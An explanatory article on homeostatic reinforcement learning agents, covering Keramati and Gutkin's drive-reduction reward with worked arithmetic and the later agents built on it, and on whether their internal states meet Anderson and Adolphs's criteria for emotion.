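# Homeostatic reinforcement learning agents and the criteria for emotion

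## The four criteria and the question they raise for machines

A homeostatic reinforcement learning agent is a computer program that learns to keep its internal variables near fixed target levels. The variables may stand for stored energy, water or body temperature, and the program receives reward when an action brings them closer to target. In 2014, the biologist David Anderson and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, both at the California Institute of Technology, proposed four criteria for recognising an emotional state in any species without first settling whether the animal feels anything. They had flies, worms and mice in mind, but the wording does not restrict the criteria to living things.

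An agent with a simulated energy store might seek food when the store runs low and stop eating when it is full. The emptier the store, the more the agent values food relative to the other things it could pursue. Its internal state has roughly the properties by which Anderson and Adolphs would recognise an emotion in a fruit fly: it comes in degrees, favours some actions over their opposites, lasts for a while and affects more than one behaviour. But most people would call an animal that behaved like this hungry, without attributing an emotion to it. This raises the question of whether the agent's state is an emotion or only a need.

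In reinforcement learning, the agent is the part of the system that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives information about its situation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that links situations to actions is the agent's policy. Learning changes the policy to increase total reward over time, with later reward usually counting for less than immediate reward. Many agents also store an estimate of how much reward will follow a given situation or action, called the learned value. In most applications a designer ties reward to some outside event, such as winning a game. A homeostatic agent's reward depends instead on the distance between its internal variables and their setpoints, the levels at which it is best to keep them. These terms do not imply any psychological state, so a program that maximises reward need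 not enjoy it.

### Emotion as a central state

*A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) distinguishes emotion from feeling, which people ordinarily treat as the same thing. On this account, an emotion is an internal state of the central nervous system. Particular stimuli, from outside or inside the body, trigger the state, which then causes several things in parallel: visible behaviour, bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, changes in thinking and, in humans, a conscious feeling. These effects can serve as evidence of the emotion because they are consequences of it rather than parts of it.

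Many psychological theories instead count the whole bundle, including the feeling, as the emotion. William James went further in 1884 and reversed the causal order. In the usual paraphrase, a person feels afraid because he runs from the bear. Anderson and Adolphs agree with Darwin and common sense that the state causes the behaviour, but they allow for a loop, since a behaviour, once begun, becomes a stimulus that acts back on the state.

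If feeling is one effect among several, it can be absent while the emotion is present. The reasons for accepting this are partly practical. Researchers can currently assess feelings only through verbal report, so if they equate emotions with feelings, they can study emotions only in humans. Biologists have learned a great deal about vision from animals without explaining conscious sight, and Anderson and Adolphs see no reason to treat emotion differently. They also cite some evidence that people can have emotions without being aware of them. Adolphs (2026) states in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* that this approach sets aside the question of experience and does not deny that animals have feelings.

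The review *Animal emotion* classes Anderson and Adolphs's proposal as a prescriptive definition, in which theorists choose key features of human emotion and use the word to mean those features when they study animals. Different prescriptive definitions give different answers about which animals have emotions, and the same must hold for machines. If an artificial agent meets the four criteria, it has an emotion in Anderson and Adolphs's sense, but a critic who rejects their definition can say that it has something else.

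### Scalability, valence, persistence and generalization

Anderson and Adolphs call the four properties "emotion primitives", building blocks that different emotions share across species. They ask whether a fly has a central state with the general features of emotion, not whether it has fear or anger as humans know them.

Scalability means that the state varies in intensity, as when a person is annoyed, angry or furious. A rise in intensity can also change the kind of behaviour. An octopus camouflages itself when a threat is distant, then squirts ink and jets away as the threat comes nearer. Theorists of predator imminence describe the same pattern in other prey animals, which freeze while they may still escape notice and flee once the predator is close. In 2014 Anderson and Adolphs knew of few such switches in fruit flies, and they described how a graded internal state leads to a choice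 between distinct actions as poorly understood.

In most of psychology, valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Anderson and Adolphs want something an observer can see, so they return to Darwin's principle of antithesis, which holds that opposite emotions produce opposite movements. Approach and withdrawal are the simplest pair. A more elaborate possible example comes from the male fruit fly, which extends one wing horizontally and vibrates it to court a female, but raises both wings towards the vertical to threaten a rival. Anderson and Adolphs acknowledge that in humans, fear widens the eyes and nostrils while disgust narrows them, even though both emotions are negative. Opposite movements therefore don't always correspond to opposite ends of a scale from bad to good. This matters for a machine because we can't assume that its states feel pleasant or unpleasant.

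They use "persistence" to mean that the state, or the behaviour it causes, outlasts the stimulus. Repeated puffs of air agitate fruit flies, which keep moving more than usual after the puffs stop. Dopamine regulates how long this lasts. Persistence and scalability may have a common source. A neural circuit that adds up signs of danger over time holds a running total, which can vary in size and can remain after the signs stop. Adolphs later describes two ways brains seem to achieve persistence: neurons that excite one another in loops, and slow-acting chemical messengers such as neuropeptides.

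Generalization is the broadest of the four criteria. It includes carry-over from one context to another. Experimenters shook honeybees vigorously and then gave them an ambiguous odour, and the bees responded in what the researchers called a pessimistic way. The shaking had nothing to do with the odour, so something inside the bees must have carried its influence from one situation to the next.

The criterion also covers different causes producing the same state. Darwin's example was the adult cat that kneads a soft blanket. Kneading makes a nursing mother's milk flow and is useless on a blanket, but the blanket presumably puts the cat in the same pleasant state as nursing did, and that state produces the movement. Learning adds more causes. After enough pairings with an electric shock, a harmless tone will make a rodent freeze.

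Finally, one state has many effects. A fear-like state produces freezing or flight, releases stress hormones, raises heart rate and blood pressure and, in humans, alters attention and memory. Adolphs calls this arrangement of many causes and many effects "fan-in/fan-out". In vertebrates, he locates the point where the causes converge and the effects begin in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain structure that receives signals about many kinds of threat and coordinates movement, breathing and circulation in response.

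Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, hold that science needs internal states because a single state linking many stimuli to many responses makes the relationship between them intelligible. Behaviourists tried to map stimuli directly onto responses and failed because there were too many of both.

### What the criteria exclude

Anderson and Adolphs designed the criteria to exclude stimulus-response reflexes. A tap below the kneecap only moves the leg, no other kind of stimulus produces the movement, and it ends almost at once. Small animals are harder to judge. When a fly jumps at a passing shadow, an observer cannot tell from the jump alone whether it is a reflex or the result of a lasting internal state that will affect what the fly does next. Researchers have since measured scalability, persistence and generalization in flies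 exposed to such shadows. In an article for the Simons Foundation, Anderson and Adolphs conclude that the fly's state qualifies as an emotion primitive because these properties distinguish it from a simple reflex.

Adolphs suggests a possible reason why valence is missing from that list. He argues that reflexes already have valence, since they too move an animal towards things or away from them, and that emotions inherited it. Only the other three criteria begin to distinguish emotions from reflexes. The escape circuits of crayfish and squid, in which one neuron or a handful of them triggers the behaviour, fail all three: their responses are all-or-nothing and do not last, and they respond to few stimuli and produce few behaviours. Valence is therefore the one criterion of the four that a reflex can meet, even though, according to the entry on emotion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive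 Science (OECS), researchers broadly agree that it defines the whole family of emotions, moods and other affective states.

The criteria are a starting point rather than a strict checklist. The 2014 paper recommends looking for behaviours with "some or all" of the properties, then interfering with the suspected state to test whether it controls them. Adolphs has since pointed to intermediate cases. The courtship rituals of birds persist and unfold in complex sequences, but they tend to be all-or-none and respond to narrow triggers. He suspects that the line biologists draw below true emotion may be partly a matter of convention.

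Distinguishing an emotion from a reflex is different from distinguishing it from a motivational state, such as hunger, which directs behaviour towards meeting a need. The 2014 paper does not attempt the second distinction. At one point it uses the phrase "arousal/drive/motivation" as though the three terms might name a single graded quantity. It also mentions hunger in passing, under another researcher's label of "homeostatic emotion", though Adolphs in 2026 declines to call hunger an emotion. The omission matters more for a homeostatic agent, whose states could be motivational rather than emotional, than for a fly under a shadow, where the main alternative to an emotion is a reflex.

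A longer list of features might close it. Adolphs and Andler published an extended table of features in 2018 and referred readers to a fuller discussion in *The neuroscience of emotion* (Adolphs and Anderson, 2018), which has a chapter on the building blocks and features of emotions. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino lists the table's entries in a commentary on Adolphs and Andler's article. Besides the original four, they include an appraisal of the stimulus, effects that engage the whole organism, a tendency to interrupt ongoing behavior, some capacity for regulation, and expressions that can communicate. A genuine emotion should show most of these features, but not every instance has to show all of them.

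Scarantino complains that the entries are platitudes of folk psychology. Adolphs and Andler drew up the table by looking for what states already called emotions have in common, so a theory built on it risks describing the everyday concept rather than a scientific kind. The objection has some force, and the originators themselves call the list preliminary in their Simons Foundation article. Adolphs still calls it provisional in 2026. The additions are nevertheless useful for machines, because a programmer can easily supply a graded, lasting variable, but a state that interrupts other activity and coordinates a whole body requires more architecture.

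### Robots

In their 2014 paper, Anderson and Adolphs respond to the objection that flies and worms are only complicated little robots, sets of reflexes joined by feedback loops. If so, they answer, it should be possible in principle to build a robot that has emotions. But programmers can make a robot reproduce emotional behaviour convincingly, much as an actor does, and this does not show that a central state causes the behaviour. A robot without such a state lacks emotions by definition. They also argue that an insect in which researchers find central emotion states is more than a robot. Once neuroscientists understand how brains encode these states, they suggest, someone may be able to build approximations to them in silicon.

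The warning about actors applies more to a robot with a smiling face than to a homeostatic agent, which typically has no face or voice to display emotion with. The agent's behaviour depends on an internal variable, which is at least the sort of thing the condition requires.

Fluent talk about emotion would not meet the condition either. Adolphs describes the patient S.M., who had lost the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, on both sides of her brain. She could describe fear, its causes and the behaviour that goes with it. But she handled snakes and spiders, and she did not learn to fear a neutral signal paired with something unpleasant. She had the concept of fear without the state, and Adolphs remarks that the concept is just what a large language model would have.

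Adolphs and Andler go further than the 2014 paper and hold that robots could certainly have emotions in principle. On their functionalist view, an emotion is defined by its pattern of causes and effects, which very different hardware can preserve. They add that a function requires a history of evolution, learning or engineering, so a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that had just come into existence would not yet have emotions. Scarantino thinks they must choose between these two accounts of function. If present causes and effects determine the function, the copy has emotions, but if history alone does, observing present behaviour will not reveal the function. Neither account rules out emotions in a homeostatic agent, because its internal variables have both present effects and a history of design and training.

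The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a more basic doubt in *What is An Emotion?*, a dialogue with Adolphs and the physicist Leonard Mlodinow, who moderates. Mlodinow describes a woman who sees a threatening figure on a dark street and walks fast for several minutes afterwards, and a fruit fly that speeds up after a threat and keeps going just as long. Adolphs says that both exhibit fear. Barrett replies that an observer has inferred the fear in both cases rather than observed it. An animal that keeps still in an unfamiliar cage may be afraid, or it may be saving energy, and she sees no objective way to decide.

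Part of this problem disappears with an artificial agent. Its programmer can read the energy variable, change it, and watch how the agent's behavior changes, so the variable's existence and effects are not in doubt. The agent's behavior is also not simply reflexive, because it will cross the room for a piece of food when its energy store is empty but not when the store is full. The remaining dispute is whether the internal state that links the food to the response is an emotion or a need, and that depends a good deal on how the agent computes its reward.

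## How a homeostatic agent turns need into reward

The idea that reward is the relief of a need is older than reinforcement learning. The American psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on it in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) that dominated psychology through the 1940s and 1950s. For Hull, a need arises when the body departs from its best condition, as when it is short of water. The need produces a drive, which pushes the animal to act. Anything that reduces the drive is rewarding, so the animal tends to repeat whatever it did just before the reduction.

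The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out to repair the theory in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and, at greater length, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). The theory cannot explain many things that animals do. They eat and drink before they run short of anything, and a cue for cold makes them shiver while they are still warm, which increases drive. Money, or a light that comes on before food, can reward behaviour without directly meeting a bodily need. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk to drink but, according to Keramati and Gutkin, they don't learn to run for milk that goes straight into the stomach, even though it relieves the same need. Animals also seek out saccharin, which has no calories. The theory has trouble even with ordinary food, because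 digestion can take hours and an animal would struggle to connect the relief with the action that got the food.

Keramati and Gutkin addressed this by combining Hull's idea with modern reinforcement learning. Models of homeostasis describe when an animal should correct a deficit, but not how it learns which actions will correct it. Reinforcement learning describes how an agent can learn this from reward, but someone has to specify the reward. Others had already combined the two. In 1994 Hugues Bersini simulated an agent that was punished whenever its internal variables left a safe zone, and in 2006 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto computed a robot's reward from differences in drive. Keramati and Gutkin added a general formula for drive and a proof about what an agent achieves when it maximises this kind of reward.

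### From internal state to reward

Suppose an agent regulates its energy and its water. Its internal state, H, is then a pair of numbers, and so is its setpoint, H∗, say 10 and 10. An agent with 8 units of energy and 7 of water has deficits of 2 and 3. The drive, D, compresses these deficits into a single number:

D(H) = (|h₁∗ − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂∗ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

To compute it, take the distance of each variable from its setpoint, ignoring the direction, and raise it to the power n. Then add up the results and take the m-th root. Drive is zero at the setpoint and positive everywhere else. The modeller chooses m and n. If both are 1, drive is the plain sum of the deviations. If both are 2, it is the Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line from the internal state to the setpoint. (Keramati and Gutkin attach the Euclidean distance to m = n = 1 in the published 2014 paper, which is correct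 only for an agent with a single variable. Their 2011 paper has it right.)

When the agent acts, it receives an outcome, K, which the model describes by its effect on each variable. A unit of food adds 1 to energy and nothing to water. The internal state moves from H to H + K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The reward r is positive when an outcome brings the agent closer to its setpoint, which is relief, and negative when the outcome pushes it further away, which Keramati and Gutkin treat as punishment.

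Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, so that when only one variable is out of place, drive is the square of its deviation. An agent with an energy deficit of 5 has a drive of 25. One unit of food reduces the deficit to 4 and the drive to 16, giving a reward of 9. At a deficit of 2, the same unit reduces drive from 4 to 1, giving a reward of 3. If the agent has a water deficit of 3 as well as the energy deficit of 2, its drive is the square root of 16 + 81, or about 9.85. After the food, it is the square root of 1 + 81, or about 9.06. The reward is only about 0.8 because thirst accounts for most of the drive and food doesn't reduce thirst. If an agent with an energy deficit of 1 and no thirst eats three units at once, it overshoots by 2, its drive rises from 1 to 4, and the reward is −3.

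Keramati and Gutkin recommend setting n > m > 1, because this reproduces four patterns in animal behaviour: bigger portions are worth more, up to the setpoint; food is worth more to a hungrier animal; an unrelated need lowers the value of food; and each extra unit adds less value than the one before, which makes the agent averse to risk. Plain Euclidean distance would not reproduce the second pattern, because it makes a unit of food worth exactly 1 to an agent that lacks only food, however hungry the agent is.

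The first two patterns match experiments in which rats have to press a lever more times for each successive reward. Rats keep pressing longer when the portions are larger and when the rats are hungrier. Evidence for the third pattern includes animals whose appetite for phosphorus falls when they lack calcium, and hungry animals that lose interest in sex. All of these findings were already known and guided the choice of formula, so they aren't independent support for the model.

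Keramati and Gutkin tested the fourth pattern in a simulation. An agent moved between two compartments. One gave it 2 units of energy every time, and the other gave 8 units a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Both averaged 2 units, and the agent spent energy at the same average rate, so it could stay at its setpoint in the safe compartment. It learned to prefer that one because the risky compartment moved it away from its setpoint. By the arithmetic of the example above, an agent at its setpoint that burns 2 units and enters the risky compartment ends up 2 units short three times in four, with a drive of 4, and 6 units over one time in four, with a drive of 36.

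The −3 for the oversized meal is a prediction of Keramati and Gutkin's model. Many earlier models computed reward by multiplying the size of an outcome by the current level of deprivation, so more food was always better for a hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin show that this multiplication is a linear approximation to their own formula, accurate for small outcomes but not for large ones. Their model predicts that as portions grow, value will rise, peak and then fall, eventually below zero.

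### Learning from relief

A reward computed in this way can go into almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. The only change is that the agent's situation now includes its internal state (how hungry or cold it is) as well as its external one (where it is and what it can see). The agent learns a separate value for each action in each combination of the two. Keramati and Gutkin admitted in 2011 that there are soon too many combinations to learn separately, and later agents use neural networks to avoid this problem.

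Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give Q-learning as an example of a suitable algorithm. After each action the agent computes a prediction error:

prediction error = r + γ × (value of the best action available next) − (value stored for the action just taken)

The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A positive error means things went better than the agent expected. The agent adds a fraction of the error to the stored value, so a positive error raises the value and a negative one lowers it.

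Suppose an agent has an energy deficit of 2 and can eat one unit per step. Its drive goes from 4 to 1 to 0, so its rewards are 3 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the correct value of starting the meal is 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. An agent that has never eaten stores a value of zero for everything, so the first bite produces an error of 3. After enough meals, it expects 3.9 at the start and 1 after the first bite. Eating still reduces its drive by the same amount, but the error at the first bite is now 3 + 0.9 × 1 − 3.9 = 0.

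This process deals with one of Hull's difficulties. If a light reliably comes on before food, it leads to a situation with a high learned value, so actions that turn on the light acquire value too, even though the light itself reduces no drive. Money would work the same way.

Learned values are also hard to adjust when an animal's needs change. Habits, on the usual account in neuroscience, are values that an animal stores without any record of which outcome earned them. If an animal acquires habits while slightly hungry and then becomes very hungry, it cannot pick out the ones that lead to food and strengthen only those. As a crude fix, Keramati and Gutkin propose multiplying every stored value by the ratio of the new drive to the old. If hunger quadruples drive, every habit becomes four times as strong, including the habit of looking for water. They argue that this gives the right answer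 only when all deficits grow in the same proportion. But it agrees with other researchers' suggestion, borrowed from Hull's notion of a "generalized drive", that hunger energises well-practised behaviour of every kind.

### Relief and staying near the setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin's central result is that an agent that maximizes relief also minimizes its drive over time. This isn't obvious, because an agent could in principle get a lot of relief by first making itself very hungry.

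Write D₀ for the agent's drive at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on for its drive after each step. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂, and the rest follow suit. Collecting the terms gives

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

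The bracket on the right is the discounted sum of all later drives. The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing that sum. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, where the final drive is zero. It also holds for an agent that never stops, provided its drive stays within some limit, because discounting shrinks the remaining term toward zero.

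An agent rewarded for reducing its drive therefore has the same optimal policy as an agent penalised at every step for its current drive. The meal described above takes drive from 4 to 1 to 0 and yields a total discounted reward of 3.9, which is 4 − 0.1 × 1. If the agent instead starves itself to a deficit of 3 and then eats three units at once, its drive goes from 4 to 9 to 0, and its rewards are −5 and 9. The second reward is three times the largest one in the ordinary meal, but starving first lowers the total to −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1, which is 4 − 0.1 × 9.

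The argument fails if γ is 1. The factor 1 − γ becomes zero, the later drives cancel, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. Both meals then give a total reward of 4. An agent rewarded for reducing its drive would have no reason to prefer either meal, and it could enter a dangerous state without losing any total reward, as long as it came back. An agent penalised for its level of drive would still distinguish the meals, because the drives it adds up total 1 in the first case and 9 in the second.

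Keramati and Gutkin illustrate the point with a walker who must cross a hill in an hour and wants to spend as little time as possible high up. Without discounting, the sum of the walker's climbs and descents depends only on where the walk begins and ends, but the summed height still varies with the route. Keramati and Gutkin mistakenly write that the summed height, too, depends only on the two ends.

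Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to remain stable. One of the journal's reviewers objected that an animal's body temperature can't rise to 45°C and then return to 37°C, because the animal dies at 45°C, so discounting solves a problem that arises only in the model. The reviewer thought the growing uncertainty of the future was a much more plausible reason to discount. They replied that their point was formal, and withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation. The algebra also suggests that discounting is necessary only for an agent rewarded for reducing its drive. Evolution could have avoided the problem by penalising the level of drive instead.

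Another reviewer complained that the proof assumes much of what it establishes. If drive is defined as distance from the setpoint and reward as a fall in drive, then seeking reward will, unsurprisingly, keep the agent close to the setpoint. In response, Keramati and Gutkin added the words "within this framework" to their abstract. They also concede that the theory covers only rewards tied to a setpoint, which excludes company, novelty and, as the reviewer pointed out, sex. These points fairly limit what the theorem shows about animals, but they matter less for an artificial agent, whose designer can define reward as a fall in drive.

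Two agents with the same optimal policy can learn different values for the same situation. At the start of the ordinary meal, the agent rewarded for reducing drive has a learned value of 3.9, while the agent penalised for drive has a learned value of −1. Both will eat, so an observer who looked only at behaviour could not tell them apart. This bears on whether valence belongs to the level of drive or to its change.

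### Acting before the need arises

Anticipation was the hardest fact for Hull's theory to explain, and the 2011 paper explains it with a small calculation. An animal at its normal temperature receives a cue that cold is coming. It can shiver now to raise its temperature by some amount. The cold will then lower its temperature by a fixed amount, and one step later its temperature will return to normal. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when γ is just below 1, the best policy is to warm up by half the expected drop.

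Suppose the cold will lower an animal's temperature by 4 degrees, and drive is again the square of the deviation. An animal that waits has a drive of 0 before the cold arrives and 16 after. An animal that first warms itself by 2 degrees has a drive of 4 both before and after the cold arrives, so it accepts a small discomfort to avoid a large one. When it begins to shiver, its drive is zero and the immediate reward for shivering is −4. The learned value of shivering explains why it shivers anyway, because that value includes what will happen when the cold arrives.

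The 2014 paper applies the idea to a 1980 experiment by J. G. Mansfield and C. L. Cunningham. Each day they gave rats a distinctive cue and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. They took the rats' temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes afterwards. On the first day it fell markedly, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

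Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents in the same position. Each agent saw the cue and could then start a warming response or do nothing. The alcohol arrived an hour later either way, and the agent's reward for its choice was the discounted sum of its changes in drive over the next 24 hours. The agents came to choose the warming response, and their average temperature changed over the eight days much as the rats' had. When the alcohol stopped, the simulated temperature also overshot.

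A reviewer suspected that such results came purely from tuning the free parameters. Keramati and Gutkin answered that they had fitted the parameters to the eight training days only, then reused them for the days without alcohol and the day when the injections resumed. Only the training curve is therefore a fit, and the model's results for the later days are predictions of data that already existed. The prediction is fairly easy, because once an agent warms itself at the cue, its temperature has to overshoot if nothing cools it. The more informative result is that agents rewarded only for relief learn the response at all.

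A reviewer thought that Keramati and Gutkin had merely reinvented the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's theory of incentive salience. In that theory, cues that predict reward become attractive themselves, and the animal's current bodily state strengthens or weakens the attraction. Keramati and Gutkin replied that in the mathematical version of the theory, the current state multiplies the value of the cue, and an animal at its normal temperature has no deviation to multiply by. On their reading, incentive salience therefore cannot explain why the rat warms itself before the alcohol arrives.

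Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal should be able to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth, in response to a cue for cold. They contrast this with allostasis, the theory that the body regulates itself by predicting its needs. As they read that theory, anticipatory responses are reflexes, such as shivering.

### Staying out of danger

It seems that an agent that learns by experience would have to reach a body temperature of 45°C to learn that it is bad, which could kill it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent with one internal variable, which had a setpoint of zero and started 30 units away from it. The agent had no prior learning, and at each step it could move the variable up or down by one.

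Such an agent starts by wandering at random, and a random walk rarely goes far in one direction without turning back. The chance of choosing the same direction ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. The agent is punished for each step away from the setpoint, so when it returns to a place it has visited, it is less likely to repeat the harmful step. One agent that ran for a million steps never went beyond 40 units. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the average state settled at the setpoint, and the largest deviation by any agent was 61.

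This simulation is not fitted to animal data. It shows that the agent can learn without exploring everything, but the agent's safety is only probabilistic. Nothing in the simulation kills an agent, and a deviation of 61 is about twice what the agents started with. Whether that counts as safe depends on what deviation would be fatal, which the model does not specify. The agents also stayed within bounds when Keramati and Gutkin set γ to 1, which removes discounting. This particular agent therefore apparently doesn't need discounting to behave well, although their proof requires it.

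### Taste, thirst and overeating

To explain why milk in the stomach is a poor reward, Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates from taste, smell and texture what food will do to its internal state, and computes its reward from that estimate before the food reaches its blood. The internal state itself changes according to the food's actual effect. If the animal tastes nothing, it expects no effect and gets no reward. Saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the animal overestimate its effect. The assumption also means that reward is immediate, which fits the burst of activity dopamine neurons show as soon as an animal unexpectedly receives food.

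They tested the assumption against an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty pigeons learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key supplied water instead. It delivered the water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The group that received water by mouth pecked the yellow key more and more, then less, while the group that received it through the tube never took up pecking it.

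The simulated agents began 50 units short of their setpoint and behaved the same way. In the first group, pecking rose as the agents learned what the yellow key did and fell as their thirst went away. Producing the whole curve takes both conventional reinforcement learning, which can explain the rise, and conventional models of homeostasis, which can explain the fall. In the second group, the agents' estimate for the yellow key stayed at zero, so they had no reason to peck it. But Keramati and Gutkin had set that estimate to zero by hand, which guaranteed that the agents would fail to learn.

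Keramati and Gutkin fitted their parameters to this part of the experiment and then used them on a second part, in which the birds received different proportions of their water by mouth and by tube. McFarland had found that the birds stopped after taking in a certain total, whatever the route, and the agents did the same. An agent that got half its water by tube responded more slowly, because each peck seemed to bring only half as much, but it stopped at the same point. Keramati and Gutkin drew a new prediction from this, that animals will reach satiety sooner when more of the water comes by mouth.

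Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better, independently of what happened in the mouth. They take this as support for the model, since an animal could use such information to correct its estimates. But the result also means that water's effects inside the body can teach an animal something without help from taste, and a fixed estimate of zero for unsensed water cannot account for such learning.

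The editors of the journal raised a broader objection, that people and animals overeat and take drugs, neither of which looks like the defence of a setpoint. In response, Keramati and Gutkin included simulations in which very palatable food earns a bonus, T, that has nothing to do with need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Agents that started 50 units below their setpoint and had ordinary food, for which T is zero, ate until they reached it and stayed there. Agents with palatable food of the same nutritional content settled above the setpoint and ate more in total. When both foods were available, agents preferred the palatable one and again settled above the setpoint.

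If drive is the square of the deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). With T at 4 and K at one unit of nutrition per bite, the agent defends a level 2 units too high. It also behaves exactly as if it overestimated its hunger by 2 units. This describes overeating neatly but doesn't explain it, because Keramati and Gutkin introduced T to produce the behaviour. The bonus also breaks the link between reward and stability, since an agent can now earn reward while its drive goes up.

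Two more of their predictions distinguish the model from its rivals. The first is that an animal offered one outcome that moves it toward its setpoint and another that moves it away should take the helpful one first, because discounting favors early relief and delayed harm. The second concerns an animal whose reward for each lever press suddenly drops from 1 gram to 0.125 grams. In the simulation, the agent waits its usual interval, presses, gets too little to restore it, and presses several more times in quick succession before settling into a faster rhythm. Older models of homeostasis predict the faster rhythm without the burst.

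### The variables that could be an emotion

The model contains five quantities that change as the agent lives and might correspond to an emotional state. (The setpoint is excluded because it is fixed in this version.) They are easy to confuse in ordinary speech, where "hunger" might mean the empty stomach, the urge to eat or the expectation of a meal. In the model, one can occur without another. The shivering animal has no drive but has a learned reason to act, and an experienced eater gets relief without a prediction error. The table gives each quantity for the agent with an energy deficit of 2 as it takes its first bite, with γ at 0.9.

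| Variable | What it is | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state (H) | The current level of each regulated variable | Energy rises from 8 to 9, with a setpoint of 10 |
| Drive (D) | The overall distance from the setpoint, as one number | Falls from 4 to 1 |
| Drive-reduction reward (r) | The fall in drive that an outcome produces | 3, for that step only |
| Learned value | The discounted reward that the agent expects from here on | 3.9 before the bite and 1 after it, once the agent has learned |
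| Prediction error | The difference between what arrived and what the agent expected | 3 at the first meal ever, and 0 once the agent has learned |

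## What later homeostatic agents add

The agents in Keramati and Gutkin's simulations had few internal variables, few actions and no memory apart from their learned values. Later researchers have given homeostatic agents neural networks, competing needs, short-term memory, partners and bodies that need constant upkeep. They measured how well the agents regulated themselves, how long they survived and whether they cooperated. They did not test for emotion, so their work can bear on the four criteria only through the agents' design.

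### A body that needs constant upkeep

In the original formula, the internal state changes only when an outcome arrives, so an agent that reached its setpoint could stop acting and stay there. (Some of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations did add a steady loss of energy.) *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by making the agent's internal variables drift all the time, whether or not it acts. Time is also continuous, so discounting depends on how long a reward takes to arrive and not on how many actions come before it.

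Reward is now the rate at which drive is falling at each moment. The original link between reward and stability still holds, and in continuous time it becomes

total discounted reward = current drive + ln γ × (discounted total of all later drive)

The logarithm of γ, ln γ, is negative and takes the place of −(1 − γ) in the original equation.

The agent lived in a closed two-dimensional area with four resources at fixed places. It could walk, run, turn, consume a resource or sleep. Muscle fatigue grew as it moved without resting, and sleep fatigue grew if it went too long without recovering. Above one level of muscle fatigue it could no longer run, and above a higher level it could not walk either. Above a certain level of sleep fatigue, it could only sleep.

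One neural network learned to predict how the agent's body and surroundings would respond to each action. A second estimated the agent's future drive from any given state. The agent usually chose the action with the lowest predicted drive and sometimes chose at random. After training, Laurencon and colleagues mapped the second network's estimates across the area. When the agent lacked one resource, the estimates were lowest near that resource, so the value of a place depended on what the agent needed. They did not compare the agent with any other.

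*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, a follow-up by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), used two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2. Early in training the agent's stores fell below zero, which is impossible for a real store, but the agent continued. After about 3,000 iterations neither store dropped below 1 again, and by 14,000 the agent's behaviour had levelled off. This study has no comparison agent either.

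The agent stops when fatigued because the programmers made certain actions unavailable above certain thresholds. This looks like a state interrupting other behaviour, which is one of the features on Adolphs and Andler's extended list. In the 2024 version, fatigue doesn't count towards drive, so the agent gets no relief from rest itself. Laurencon and colleagues describe drive as roughly a measure of an animal's discomfort, or negative affect. But their experiments test whether the agent can find what it needs, and the results would have been the same however they had described drive.

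### Many behaviours from one reward

Neural networks let homeostatic agents handle larger problems, because a network can estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared definitions of homeostatic reward for such agents and found that a reward based on the change in drive worked best. Rewarding reductions in drive and penalising drive itself share an optimal policy, but an agent may learn more easily from one than the other.

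Laurencon and colleagues describe a 2021 agent from Yoshida's group that received information about the outside world, its own movements and its internal state. Its reward combined relief with a penalty for movement. When the researchers rewarded the agent only for catching food, it did not learn to regulate itself. This is expected, because an agent that earns the same reward for every meal has no incentive to stop eating.

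*Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) extended the approach to richer sensory input and continuous control of movement. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, simulated agents have since learned from images combined with other senses, and the method has also worked in real-world systems. In the simulations, agents learned whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating their internal state, because they had to move to get the food they needed.

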